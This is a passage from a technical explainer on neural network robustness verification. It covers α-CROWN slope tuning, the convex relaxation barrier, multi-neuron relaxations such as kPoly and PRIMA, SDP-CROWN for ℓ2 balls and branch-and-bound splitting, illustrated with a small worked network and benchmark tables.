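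Keeping one lower line therefore loses nothing compared with keeping two, provided each bound gets its own best slopes. It also avoids the exponential growth in constraints that comes from carrying both lines forward. Salman and colleagues point out that a dual search gives a usable bound whenever it is stopped, whereas a solver working on the original minimisation has to finish first.

### How α-CROWN can beat a linear program

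The equivalence assumes fixed pre-activation bounds. A verifier that uses a linear program usually computes these bounds beforehand with a faster method and then keeps the triangles fixed. α-CROWN recomputes the hidden neurons' bounds in every round, so better slopes in early layers also shrink the triangles in later ones.

Suppose a verifier has bounded $x_7$ using lower lines of slope 1 for $x_5$ and $x_6$, which gives [−2, 3], and must then compute a lower bound on $x_7 - x_9$. The true value is always 0, because $x_7$ is never negative and so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. But the triangle over [−2, 3] has the upper line $x_9 \le 0.6\,(x_7 + 2)$, which allows $x_9 = 1.2$ when $x_7 = 0$, so the linear program returns −1.2. α-CROWN can lower the slopes to 0 in the pass that bounds $x_7$. The lower bound on $x_7$ then becomes 0, which makes the neuron stable and the result exactly 0.

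A linear program can't adjust the bounds $l$ and $u$ in the same way, because the upper line $u(x-l)/(u-l)$ multiplies and divides by them. Treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

Xu and colleagues plot the effect over 200 gradient steps. The linear program's bound is at first much tighter than the one from CROWN with its usual slopes, but α-CROWN soon produces a tighter bound than the linear program. A new linear program built on α-CROWN's hidden bounds is slightly tighter again. A verifier could also solve linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, as Ehlers proposed. Each of those programs already gives the tightest bound that the triangles allow, so α-CROWN can't give tighter bounds than this method, but it is faster.

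Only the output bound enters the objective, so a gradient step may loosen some hidden bounds. LeCates and Wu's Luna therefore keeps the tightest bounds found so far and uses them whenever the new ones are worse. The gradient calculation ignores this replacement, because otherwise the slopes behind a temporarily loose bound would get a zero gradient and never improve.

### What the tuning costs and gains

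Each round repeats all of CROWN's backward passes, so the 20 rounds in LeCates and Wu's tests take at least 20 times as long as one CROWN analysis. Xu and colleagues used 100 rounds for the first bound on a problem and up to 10 for each case after splitting. They say this is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program, because a GPU can do nearly all the work.

They measured the gain inside a branch-and-bound verifier. The tests used three CIFAR-10 networks: Base with 3,172 ReLUs, Wide with 6,244 and Deep with 3,756. The limit was one hour per problem. The table gives average times in seconds:

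| Problems | Linear programs | Untuned slopes, many cases at once | Tuned slopes, one case at a time | Tuned slopes, many cases at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 361 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

With untuned slopes, the verifier was slower than the one using linear programs, even though it bounded hundreds of cases at once on a GPU. Its bounds were so loose that splitting made little progress. Tuning the slopes took extra passes but made the verifier about 5 to 50 times faster.

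Tuning also helps without splitting. In the GenBaB experiments, tuning the lines was enough to verify some images that plain CROWN could not.

For curved activations, however, the result depends on which lines the search can choose from. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) calls α-CROWN the leading method with optimisable relaxations, but proved more properties with its own family of lines, even for GELU, for which α-CROWN has specially designed lines. Its method took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on most of the MNIST networks. A different family of lines would not help for ReLU, because slopes from 0 to 1 already cover every useful combination of the triangle's two lower lines.

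### The convex relaxation barrier

Even with the best slopes, the upper bound on $x_7$ in the small network stays at 3, while the true maximum is 2. Bounding $x_7$ from above means bounding $-x_7$ from below, so both ReLUs have negative coefficients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that the slopes can be chosen freely only at unstable neurons with non-negative coefficients. Here the calculation uses only the two upper lines, so there is no slope to tune.

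The triangle linear program keeps both lower lines but gives no tighter bound, because both also hold at the input (1, 0), where the two upper lines add up to 3.

Salman and colleagues call this kind of limit the convex relaxation barrier. They consider methods that replace each activation function, over given pre-activation bounds, with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. This class includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN. The tightest choice is the convex hull of the function's graph, the smallest convex set containing it, which for ReLU is the triangle. No method in the class can give tighter bounds than optimizing over these hulls.

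They also proved that switching to a dual problem doesn't give a tighter bound. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem itself, and so does the dual of the exact, non-convex problem. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate groups.

The barrier comes from relaxing each neuron separately, not from convexity itself. The convex hull of all the outputs the network can produce would give the exact minimum margin, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. Some methods get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons jointly, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it even with a tighter relaxation of single neurons.

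### How large is the remaining gap?

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds possible with the triangles. They solved linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the margins. This took around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

They compared the results with a fast method that uses Fast-Lin's fixed slopes and with an exact solver limited to one hour. Where the solver ran out of time, the true share of robust images is known only to within a range. The next table converts their error rates into verified accuracy for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

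| Training | ε | Fixed slopes | Best triangle bounds | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5–89.8% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3–79.6% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2–95.8% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6–83.8% |
| With relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| With relaxation bounds | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

On the normally trained network at ε = 0.02, the best triangle bounds gained 8.7 percentage points over fixed slopes but fell at least 12.9 points below the true value. On the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the gap was at least 27 points. The gap almost disappeared at ε = 0.3 on the network trained to have tight relaxation bounds, but that network classified only 61% of images correctly even without perturbations.

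A second experiment looked for the largest ε that each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. It also included an intermediate method, which solved linear programs only for the margins and kept the fast method's bounds for hidden neurons. The averages on three MNIST networks were:

| Network | Training | Fixed slopes | Linear programs for margins only | Linear programs for all neurons | Smallest successful attack |
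|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| Small convolutional | With relaxation bounds | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| 9 layers of 500 | PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |

On the nine-layer network, optimising only the final step increased the certified distance by 6%, and also optimising the hidden bounds added another 30%. This supports α-CROWN's practice of tuning both. The linear-program searches had a tolerance of 5% of the fast method's distance, so the smaller differences aren't reliable.

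Across the normally and PGD-trained MNIST networks, attacks succeeded at roughly 1.5 to 5 times the best certified distance. The smallest distance at which an attack can succeed lies between the two, so these ratios may overstate how loose the certified bounds are. The fast method in these tests was weaker than CROWN, so optimal bounds probably improve on CROWN by less than the tables show.

### Do the slopes or the box cause the looseness?

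The error in $x_7$ comes from separately bounding $x_3$ and $x_4$, the pre-activations of $x_5$ and $x_6$. As the inputs range over their square, the pair $(x_3, x_4)$ fills a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The separate bounds [−2, 2] give a box with twice the area of the diamond. The network can never reach the box's corner (2, 2), where the two ReLUs add up to 4, but the upper lines must still hold there. They therefore allow a sum of 3 at the reachable point (1, 1), where the true sum is 2.

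Salman and colleagues had already identified the box as one source of looseness, along with the relaxation of each unstable neuron and errors that accumulate from layer to layer. They also proved that a layer's triangles together form the convex hull of the layer's graph over the box. So if a verifier assumes only that the layer's inputs lie in the box, it can't use a tighter convex relaxation of that layer.

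Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of loss in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the reachable pre-activations in a larger, simpler region, and functional loss comes from the linear bounds drawn over that region. They conclude that α-CROWN has no functional loss over its box, so all its looseness is geometric.

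Their test for functional loss is fairly weak because it checks only whether the linear bound on a weighted sum of ReLUs has the same minimum over the box as the sum itself. Using slope 0 for every unstable neuron would pass, even though it gives −1 instead of 0 for $y$ in the small network. The equivalence with the triangle linear program, together with Salman and colleagues' result about the hull, is better evidence that the loss doesn't come from the slopes once α-CROWN has found the best ones.

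The two losses also interact. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, shrank the region by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid but kept the upper line's usual slope, $u/(u-l)$. That slope suits the whole interval but can fit the smaller region poorly, which reintroduces functional loss. Chiu and colleagues keep the shape that the weight matrix produces from the previous layer's region, like the diamond here, and let the optimiser adjust the upper slopes too. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. These tests used ℓ2 balls, which a box fits especially badly in high dimensions, so the gain for ℓ∞ balls could be much smaller.

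## What is gained by bounding several neurons together?

In the small network, $x_3$ and $x_4$ cannot both be large. Over the square of inputs they satisfy $|x_3| + |x_4| \le 2$, which describes the diamond. Since $\max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2$, the expression $2x_5 - x_3$ equals $|x_3|$ and $2x_6 - x_4$ equals $|x_4|$. So the diamond gives

$$2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 \le 2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x_7 = x_5 + x_6 \;\le\; 1 + \tfrac12(x_3 + x_4) \;=\; 1 + x_1 \;\le\; 2$$

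This is the exact maximum. The two triangles bound $|x_3|$ and $|x_4|$ separately by 2, so they bound the sum only by 4. This leads to the value of 3 that no single-neuron method can improve. With $x_7 \le 2$, the upper bound on the margin also becomes exact, at 3.

An inequality like this one, which jointly constrains the outputs of several neurons, is a multi-neuron relaxation. The practical problem is finding useful ones in layers with hundreds of neurons. ERAN does this with geometry and a linear programming solver. For ℓ2 balls, the CROWN family has a method that needs no solver.

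### RefineZono: exact bounds for selected neurons

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, ERAN's first step in this direction. RefineZono runs DeepZ layer by layer and calls a solver to tighten the pre-activation bounds as it goes, without writing down any joint inequalities. It skips this tightening at the first layer, where DeepZ's bounds are already exact.

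In early layers the solver works on a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the standard encoding, each unstable ReLU gets a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1 - a)$$

With $a = 0$ these inequalities force $y = 0$, and with $a = 1$ they force $y = x$, so the encoding is exact. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the triangle. On the small network, a MILP finds the true range of $x_7$, [0, 2], because it covers the on and off cases of $x_5$ and $x_6$ together.

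RefineZono solves two programs per neuron, each of which can take exponential time. To limit the running time, it uses MILPs only in layers 2 to 4 of the fully connected MNIST networks and faster triangle programs in deeper layers. Each program also has a time limit, one second on these networks, after which the solver returns the best bound proved so far, which is still valid.

RefineZono also ignores neurons that are always off and ranks the rest by the width of their interval and by the total size of their outgoing weights. The neurons with the best combined rank get the full time limit, and the others get a shorter one. Reversing the order on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons meant that two fewer images were verified. In convolutional networks, RefineZono refines only the fully connected layers at the end, because the convolutional layers have too many candidates.

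On 100 MNIST images with ε = 0.02, RefineZono proved 67% of the correctly classified ones robust for a 6 × 100 network, compared with 47% for DeepPoly and 31% for DeepZ. It took 194 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took 0.2. Across ten networks, it proved more images robust than DeepPoly on six and the same number on four. But in a later test with 1,000 images and larger ε on some networks, it proved fewer than DeepPoly on three of nine networks. This may be because the solver first has to make up for DeepZ's weaker bounds.

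RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier by encoding the whole network as a MILP when DeepZ fails. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, this took 28 seconds per image on average. The same solver took 123 seconds when it started from interval bounds and 35 seconds when it started from bounds computed by linear programming.

### kPoly: convex hulls of small groups

A MILP rediscovers the dependence between neurons every time it bounds something. The kPoly verifier instead finds inequalities once and reuses them. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, explain it on an example with the same first layer as the small network. For groups of $k$ ReLUs in one layer, it works as follows:

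1. kPoly sorts the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangles and puts neurons with large areas in the same group. No neuron belongs to two groups.
2. DeepPoly bounds every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives $3^k - 1$ inequalities. For $x_3$ and $x_4$ there are eight, including $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \le 2$, and together they describe the diamond exactly.
3. kPoly cuts this region into up to $2^k$ pieces, according to which ReLUs are on. In each piece the outputs are linear functions of the inputs.
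4. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces in the $2k$-dimensional space of inputs and outputs.
5. It gives the inequalities of every group to a linear programming solver, along with the affine equations. The solver tightens the bounds of hidden neurons in fully connected MNIST networks, and in all networks it tries to prove the property itself.

For $(x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6)$, the hull has only five corners: the origin, (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0). Four of its five faces are the lower lines of the two triangles, and the fifth is the joint inequality above, which replaces both upper lines.

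The hull in step 4 is exact for the region from step 2. But that region is usually larger than the set of values the network can reach, because it restricts only a few directions and DeepPoly's bounds on the sums may be loose. Computing the hull takes exponential time in $k$ in the worst case, so kPoly computes it directly only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, it instead computes a hull for each of the ten subsets of three neurons.

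Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box around the ten outputs of an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015. The volume fell from $4.5 \cdot 10^{14}$ with triangles to $5.1 \cdot 10^{7}$ with pairs and $3.0 \cdot 10^{5}$ with groups of three. Because the box has ten dimensions, the average interval was only about five times narrower with pairs than with triangles, and about eight times narrower with groups of three.

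On a small convolutional MNIST network, kPoly verified 20 of 100 images with triangle constraints alone and 35 with joint constraints on groups of neurons. The rule for forming the groups mattered much less, since kPoly still verified 34 images with random groups.

### PRIMA: many overlapping groups

kPoly uses disjoint groups of neurons, so it misses every dependence between neurons in different groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap. The number of hulls then becomes the main obstacle, so PRIMA computes each hull approximately.

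PRIMA first divides a layer's neurons into sets, which contain 50 or 100 neurons in the ReLU experiments. Within each set, it picks groups of three such that any two share at most a chosen number of neurons. A set of 100 neurons has only 33 disjoint groups of three, but around 1,600 if two groups may share one neuron. As in kPoly, DeepPoly supplies the region for each group, with 26 inequalities per group.

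PRIMA then adds the outputs one at a time instead of computing the hull in all $2k$ dimensions at once. In the small network, it would cut the diamond at $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = 0$. On each side of $x_3 = 0$, it would add $x_6$, which is 0 in one piece and $x_4$ in the other, and merge the two pieces with a hull in three dimensions. It would then add $x_5$ and merge the two sides with a hull in four dimensions.

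PRIMA's merging step is exact in up to three dimensions but can be approximate in higher ones. The usual exact method adds one inequality at a time and can build up exponentially many intermediate corners. PRIMA instead adds all the inequalities of one shape to the other in a single step, which takes polynomial time but may miss some of the hull's faces. The result is still sound, because every inequality it returns is valid and missing one only makes the region larger.

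Computing an exact hull for four ReLUs takes several minutes, while PRIMA's takes less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than fewer large groups. On the 6 × 100 network, PRIMA's hulls for groups of three had a volume only a few percent larger than the exact ones, took a two-hundredth of the time to compute and needed a quarter as many inequalities. Having fewer inequalities also made the solver faster. Overall, verification with PRIMA's hulls took an eighth of the time and verified the same number of images.

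The next table compares the methods on the first 1,000 test images. PRIMA's results come from the list in *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* by SRI Lab, ETH Zurich, and the other results come from the kPoly paper. The last column gives the number of images that attacks failed to break.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
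| MNIST 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 369 (171 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 574 (187 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 158 | 347 (477 s) | 598 (42 s) | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 711 | 736 (40 s) | 775 (15 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD | 2/255 | 359 | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
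| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, PGD | 2/255 | 421 | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, trained with relaxation bounds | 8/255 | 243 | 245 (91 s) | 249 (64 s) | 253 |

On normally trained networks, PRIMA certified roughly two to four times as many images as DeepPoly. The gains are small on networks whose training made them easy to certify. DeepPoly took less than a second per image on the fully connected networks and 3 to 43 seconds on the others.

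Not all of this gain comes from joint constraints. kPoly and PRIMA also use linear programs and MILPs to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons in the fully connected networks. On most of the convolutional networks, PRIMA encodes part of the last layers as a MILP, which kPoly doesn't do, so the increase from 347 to 598 has at least two causes. The running times come from different machines, and PRIMA used a graphics processor for the convolutional networks.

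There is one further price for calling a solver. ERAN's guarantees against rounding errors don't extend to it.

### Joint constraints for other activations

PRIMA also handles activations that aren't piecewise linear. It splits the range of a sigmoid or tanh neuron in two, encloses each part between DeepPoly's lines, and takes the hull of the pieces. Computing an exact hull for three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA's approximation takes 10 milliseconds.

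For max pooling, it splits the region by which input is largest. With $m = \max(x_3, x_4)$ and the diamond as the region, the hull satisfies the inequality $m \le 1 + \tfrac12(x_3 + x_4) = 1 + x_1$. This gives the exact bound of 1 on $m - x_1$, whereas DeepPoly's rule gave 3.

On the eight sigmoid and tanh networks from the earlier comparison of DeepPoly with CROWN, PRIMA verified between 30 and 73 of 100 images, more than DeepPoly on every network. PRIMA took 28 to 336 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took at most one. PRIMA also verified at least as many images as plain CROWN on the six fully connected networks, but fewer on the two convolutional ones: 51 compared with 65 for sigmoid, and 30 compared with 55 for tanh. On those two networks, better lines for single neurons helped more than joint constraints built on DeepPoly's nearly flat lines.

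Müller and colleagues also tried a much larger network, which steers a car from camera images and has about 107,000 neurons. At ε = 2/255, the GPU version of DeepPoly confined the steering angle to a range of 19.6 degrees on average, and PRIMA narrowed this to 16.5. At ε = 1/255, PRIMA improved the result only slightly, and it took 130 seconds per image compared with 1.6 for the GPU version of DeepPoly.

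### What no convex relaxation can certify

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that even the largest groups don't always give exact ones. The proof considers the tightest relaxation that treats one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull over all the neurons of a layer jointly. This relaxation requires far too much computation for a large network, and neither kPoly nor PRIMA can have tighter joint constraints.

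Their counterexample has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer

$$u_1 = \max(0, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5)$$

The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The reachable pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). On this set the output is at least 1. But any convex set that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Once a relaxation has moved on to the next layer, it can no longer exclude that point, so its lower bound is at most 0.

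The small network does not have this problem. The pairs $(x_5, x_6)$ and $(x_9, x_{10})$ each fill a triangle, the first with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Triangles are already convex, so taking hulls adds no new points.

Mao and colleagues made the error in such examples as large as they liked by multiplying the output weights. Relaxing several consecutive layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either. A method that relaxes all the layers at once is exact by definition, because it takes the convex hull of the whole network's behaviour. But a method that jointly relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% can be defeated by inserting, between the two halves of the example, enough layers that copy their input, so that no jointly relaxed block connects the halves. Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh. They also formalised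 their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

These theorems show that every such relaxation fails on some network. They don't establish how often this happens in trained networks, where the measured gains from joint constraints are substantial.

### What rewriting the network changes

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. Mao and colleagues proved that every ReLU network has an equivalent network over a given input region for which the best layerwise relaxation is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. It can't be used as a verification algorithm because it requires knowing those values in advance, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has at least one network that the relaxation can bound exactly.

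They contrast this with an earlier theorem that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from single-neuron relaxations. On one fixed region, however, clipping can make even interval bounds exact. For example, $y = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and when both inputs are in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds it by [0, 2]. An extra layer that computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - y)$ clips $y$ at 1. This doesn't change any value $y$ can take, but it tightens the interval bounds to [0, 1], which is exact. The earlier theorem can therefore hold only for a stricter requirement, such as that a single network also get exact bounds on every smaller box.

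The joint relaxation meets that stricter requirement for this function without any clipping. The triangle gives $y$ an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square. Because both inputs are at most 1, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, and adding $x_2$ gives $y \le 1$. The same argument works for any box. This network has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly would have nothing to group and would use the triangle. The improvement comes from including another input of the layer in the inequality for that neuron.

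Splitting the problem into cases also makes these relaxations complete. Mao and colleagues compared how many cases each kind needs before its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. With a single-neuron relaxation, they split until every ReLU is stable. With the best layerwise relaxation, splitting can stop earlier, as soon as the reachable set stays convex after each layer, so this relaxation never needs more cases. In one constructed example, it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. A practical verifier can drop a case once the margin's lower bound is positive, even if the bounds aren't exact. ETH's MN-BaB combines splitting with multi-neuron constraints.

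### SDP-CROWN: joint bounds for ℓ2 balls

An ℓ2 ball couples neurons even more directly. If one coordinate moves by the full radius ρ, the others can't move at all. The smallest box around the ball allows all $n$ coordinates to move by ρ at once, so its corners lie $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the centre.

CROWN does use the ball in its last step, where it applies the dual norm. But it chooses each neuron's lines from that neuron's own bounds, so the lines have to hold over the whole box. Suppose the inputs of the small network lie in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1. Then $x_3^2 + x_4^2 = 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) \le 2$, so the pre-activations fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. Each has bounds $[-\sqrt2, \sqrt2]$, and the two upper lines add up to

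$$x_7 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_3 + x_4) + \sqrt2 \;=\; x_1 + \sqrt2 \;\le\; 2.41$$

although the true maximum is still 2.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes of such a bound and improve its constant. Let $c$ hold the coefficients of a layer's ReLU outputs, $g$ the slopes and $z$ the pre-activations. Neuron $i$ contributes $(c_i - g_i)z_i$ to the difference $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - g \cdot z$ if $z_i$ is positive, and $g_i|z_i|$ if it is negative. With $m_i = -\min(c_i - g_i,\, g_i,\, 0)$, the difference is therefore at least $-\sum_i m_i |z_i|$. If $z$ lies in a box or a ball of radius ρ centred on zero, this gives

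$$\text{box:}\quad c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge g \cdot z - \rho\,\|m\|_1, \qquad\qquad \text{ball:}\quad c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge g \cdot z - \rho\,\|m\|_2$$

The largest possible gain is a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, the maximum ratio of the ℓ1 norm of $m$ to its ℓ2 norm. Bounding $-x_7$ from below with $c = (-1, -1)$ and $g = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ gives $m = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The constant shrinks from $\sqrt2$ to 1, so $x_7 \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, which is exact.

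Most balls of pre-activations aren't centred on zero. For a centre $\hat z$, Chiu and colleagues replace the constant by

$$h = -\tfrac12\left[\lambda\left(\rho^2 - \|\hat z\|_2^2\right) + \tfrac1\lambda \|\phi\|_2^2\right], \qquad \phi_i = \min(c_i - g_i - \lambda \hat z_i,\; g_i + \lambda \hat z_i,\; 0)$$

Any positive λ gives a valid bound. The formula comes from semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of optimisation whose variables can include products of pairs of neurons. A full SDP has about $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ neurons and takes roughly cubic time, but this bound needs only one extra number per layer.

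The bound fits into the backward pass without a solver. When the pass reaches a ReLU layer with coefficients $c$, α-CROWN chooses the slopes $g$ as usual. SDP-CROWN then adds $h$ to the running constant instead of the sum of the lines' intercepts, and multiplies $g$ by the weight matrix to reach the previous layer. Gradient steps tune λ and the slopes together.

Chiu and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input moves. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, verified accuracy at ρ = 8/255 rose from 2.5% with α-CROWN to 63.5%, while the average time per image rose from 47 to 73 seconds. But these networks suit the method. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector already certified 47.5%.

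On the smallest MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, while a full SDP solver verified 53% in about 18 minutes each. Linear programs with the best possible triangle bounds verified only 9%.

### Keeping the shape that the weights produce

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the neurons. In the narrowest direction, the enclosure can be too wide by a factor of the matrix's largest stretch divided by its smallest, measured after rescaling the axes. The disc was exact for the small network because its first layer stretches every direction equally, which layers in ordinary trained networks generally don't do.

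A later version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape by requiring that $z = Wx + b$ for some $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid. An exact treatment involves the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix built from $W^{\mathsf T} W$ and adjustable weights on the neurons. SDP-CROWN used a crude bound on that eigenvalue, based only on the largest singular value of $W$. The new version bounds the eigenvalue by the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of the matrix, and rescales the rows to tighten this bound. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if some filter window covers both, so most of the matrix's entries are zero and a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

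The new version changes the backward pass only by optimising the slopes freely. Chiu and colleagues measured the verified accuracies below. The "Stretch factors" column refers to the simple product described above, and the first three networks were trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

| Network | ρ | Stretch factors | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
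| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 29% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 44% | 50.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 77% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small, normal | 0.15 | 0% | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, normal | 8/255 | 0% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
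| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, adversarial | 32/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

On the last network, the new version took 25 seconds per image and SDP-CROWN took 8. On the normally trained MNIST network, they took 10 and 8 seconds respectively.

On the first three networks in the table, both versions used the same balls, so the improvement there probably comes mainly from the free slopes, not the tilted shape. On the other four, Chiu and colleagues applied the new constraint only to the first layer. In a separate comparison of margin bounds on such networks, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, adding the tilted shape tightened them further, and tuning the row scaling gave the tightest bounds.

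## How does splitting into cases make the proof complete?

Branch and bound treats the on and off states of an unstable ReLU as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation and adds no error of its own.

### Three cases for the small network

In the small network, no choice of slopes gives an upper bound on $x_7$ below 3, although the true maximum is 2. Three cases are enough to prove the exact value:

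| Case | $x_5$ | $x_6$ | Upper bound on $x_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3 \le 0$ | $0$ | at most $0.5\,x_4 + 1$ | $0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 1 \le 2$ |
| $x_3 \ge 0$, $x_4 \ge 0$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $2x_1 \le 2$ |
| $x_3 \ge 0$, $x_4 \le 0$ | $x_3$ | $0$ | $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ |

Every input in the square belongs to at least one case, so $x_7 \le 2$ on the whole square. When $x_3 \le 0$, $x_4$ is still unstable, but its upper line is tight enough to prove the bound without splitting $x_4$. When $x_3 \ge 0$, a verifier must also split $x_4$, because otherwise the upper bound on $x_7$ is $1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1$, which reaches 3.

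A verifier automates this by dropping each case in which the margin's lower bound is positive and splitting the others again. It also looks for counterexamples during the search. ETH's MN-BaB verifier, introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller et al., 2022), runs the network on the input that minimises the linear lower bound. If the margin for that input is negative, the property is false and the search ends.

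Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, a linear program can find the exact minimum in each case, as in Reluplex. The property holds if and only if all these minima are positive, so the method is complete. This argument applies only to piecewise linear activations, because sigmoid and tanh stay curved however often the verifier splits them.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can instead cut the input box in half. This narrows the pre-activation bounds of many neurons at once, but the cuts don't follow the lines along which ReLUs switch on. Halving the square at $x_1 = 0$ lowers the bound on $x_7$ to 1.33 on the left, but only to 2.67 on the right. A square of side δ in the corner at (1, 1), however small, contains inputs on both sides of $x_4 = 0$, and its bound is $2 + \delta/2$. Input splitting therefore brings the bound arbitrarily close to 2 but never exactly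 to 2. This is usually enough to prove robustness, which only requires a positive margin.

Whether to split inputs or neurons depends largely on the number of inputs. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and controllers that take a handful of physical quantities. Image verifiers split neurons instead, because halving every pixel's range just once would give far too many boxes to check.

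### How β-CROWN uses a split

Splitting a neuron does two things. It makes the ReLU linear, and it restricts the inputs that belong to the case. Plain back-substitution uses only the first. Consider

$$v = x_1 + x_2 - x_5$$

which equals $\min(0, x_3)$ and so never exceeds 0. In the case $x_3 \le 0$, $x_5$ is 0 and $v = x_1 + x_2$. Back-substitution maximises this over the whole square and returns 2, at the input (1, 1), which doesn't belong to the case. Before the split, a lower line of slope 1 would have given the exact bound of 0, so ignoring the constraint can make a split worse than useless.

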